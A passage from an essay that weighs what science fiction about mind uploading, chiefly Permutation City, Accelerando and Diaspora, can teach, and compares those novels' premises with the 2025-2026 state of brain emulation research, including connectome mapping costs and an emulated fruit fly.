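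Hanson wanted to fill the gap by using economics to work out the consequences of the kind of assumption a novelist would make. One example is his essay on uploads, and another asks how intelligent machines would affect wages. At first the machines do only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage and make human workers more productive at the rest, so wages rise. Later they can do most jobs, and wages may fall as fast as the price of computers. In both cases he keeps the premise of a science fiction story and discards the plot. Yudkowsky's essay gives no reason to object to this method, except that someone still has to choose which premises to analyze.

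Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, defended fiction more directly. In *fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), he conceded that stories provide little evidence, but argued that they can provide insight. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would already have considered every possibility and would have no use for insight. People haven't considered every possibility, so a story can help by showing them one they should have been taking seriously. Dai said that insights from one piece of fiction published in 1992 had greatly influenced his life, but the date rules out *Permutation City*, *Diaspora* and *Accelerando*.

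In the comments, one reader who seldom found valuable insights in science fiction made an exception for "The Cookie Monster". Another, who had reread the story that day, asked what the insight was, because nothing obvious had struck them. Vinge's story is about as clear a warning against being uploaded as anyone has written, so the exchange suggests that even an attentive reader may miss such a warning.

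Another commenter thought that in a sane world people would learn about possible futures from serious analysis, not stories. The person they were replying to agreed, but pointed out that readers who waited for serious studies would never have come across some of these ideas. That was largely true of uploading in the early 1990s, when Hanson could cite only a handful of works.

*Learning from counterfactuals*, a later essay, adds that readers can learn from their own reactions to imagined disasters, and that its author's reactions to catastrophes in fiction still inform real decisions. One commenter saw no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from any other, as long as people are clear about what it is evidence of. On that view, *Permutation City* is good evidence of what Egan thought worth imagining in 1994 but poor evidence of what the 2050s will be like.

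A story can also serve as a thought experiment if readers can check its steps. Readers have checked steps in *Permutation City*, and one of them, Yair Glasner, corrected Durham's Garden of Eden argument. The poverty of Egan's Copies also holds up when checked, since it follows from the slowdown and the price of processors. The broken lever on Durham's parachute shows that a man could sabotage his own Copy's escape, but we can't calculate from the story how many people would.

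Checking a story works best on what follows from its premise, and it can't show that the premise will come true. The novels' most important premise is that engineers can upload minds before they can build artificial minds that are as good.

### Which minds came first

In *Permutation City*, John Vines makes the first Copy in 2024. In *Accelerando*, uploaded lobsters are running on computers by about 2010, and Manfred expects the first human uploads within a couple of years. The lobsters get their job because Bob Franklin doubts that anyone can write a good enough artificial mind within the decade. Hanson made the same assumption in 1994, but he used the "If" in his title, *If Uploads Come First*, to mark it as an assumption.

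As of 2026, people in many occupations use artificial intelligence systems that companies trained on large amounts of data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show the connections between cells is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 nerve cells.

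Mapping nerve cells has become much cheaper. Reconstructing one cost about $16,500 in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, so even at the zebrafish price a complete map would cost about $8.6 trillion. A map alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show how the cells behave. Researchers have to record that from living brains, and they have never recorded more than 90 per cent of the nerve cells at once in any animal, even a worm with 302.

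The novelists expected processor speed to be the bottleneck. In Egan's 2050, scanning is routine but processors are too slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain needs about 100 trillion operations a second. One current graphics processor can supply that, though it has well under a third of the memory the model needs. They find that the field most lacks data, so processor speed isn't what is holding it back. Egan may still turn out to be right about human brains, especially if a faithful model has to include chemical details that today's models omit.

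The closest real counterpart to Stross's lobsters is an emulated fruit fly. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, which walks, grooms itself and feeds. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model has over 125,000 nerve cells, and the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years. Eon had not yet released the new part of the work, which joins the brain to the body.

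*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how much of a model of the fly's brain is measured and how much is assumed. The wiring and the number of contacts between cells come from a real fly. Researchers used software to guess from images which chemical each contact uses. Every cell in the model has the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these one cell at a time. When researchers stimulate the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spreads to the cell that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. They also tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some held while others failed.

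In Ведомости's *Ученые создали цифровую копию мозга насекомого* (2026), the neurobiologist Vladimir Arkhipov also stressed that the fly model's nerve cells are simplified and called the problems of emulating a human brain immeasurably harder. Stross's lobsters, which could negotiate a contract, had about ten million nerve cells each, some eighty times as many as the fly model.

*Permutation City* and *Accelerando* were wrong to put uploads before AI, at least for the dates they gave. *Diaspora* puts mass uploading late in the twenty-first century, which nobody can rule out yet. Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect such errors, since a novelist has to choose one order of events. Hanson could make his claims conditional, and his reasoning about what happens if uploads come first is as sound or unsound as it was in 1994. But a reader who studied only that case would have prepared for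 uploads instead of AI. The other order was available in non-fiction at the time, since Moravec expected machines to overtake people and offered uploading as a way to catch up.

The reversal affects some of the dangers more than others. Franklin would now try a trained system before hiring uploaded lobsters. The fall in wages that Hanson described requires a period when uploads exist and human skills are still scarce, and that period may never come. If a human upload does arrive, it will enter a market where purpose-built software already does the bookkeeping. The dangers of theft, captivity and editing don't depend on which technology comes first, because anyone who holds a file of somebody's mind can copy or change it, whatever other software exists.

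Artificial intelligence may also bring uploading closer. Zanichelli and colleagues credit it with much of the fall in mapping costs, because it traces nerve cells through thousands of images, work that people once did by hand.

It has also made something like Stross's reconstructed people easier to build than his uploads. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on one person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up a memory. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it had no such memory. The leaflet in "Elector" similarly warns the Vile Offspring's reconstructed dead that they remember lives they never lived.
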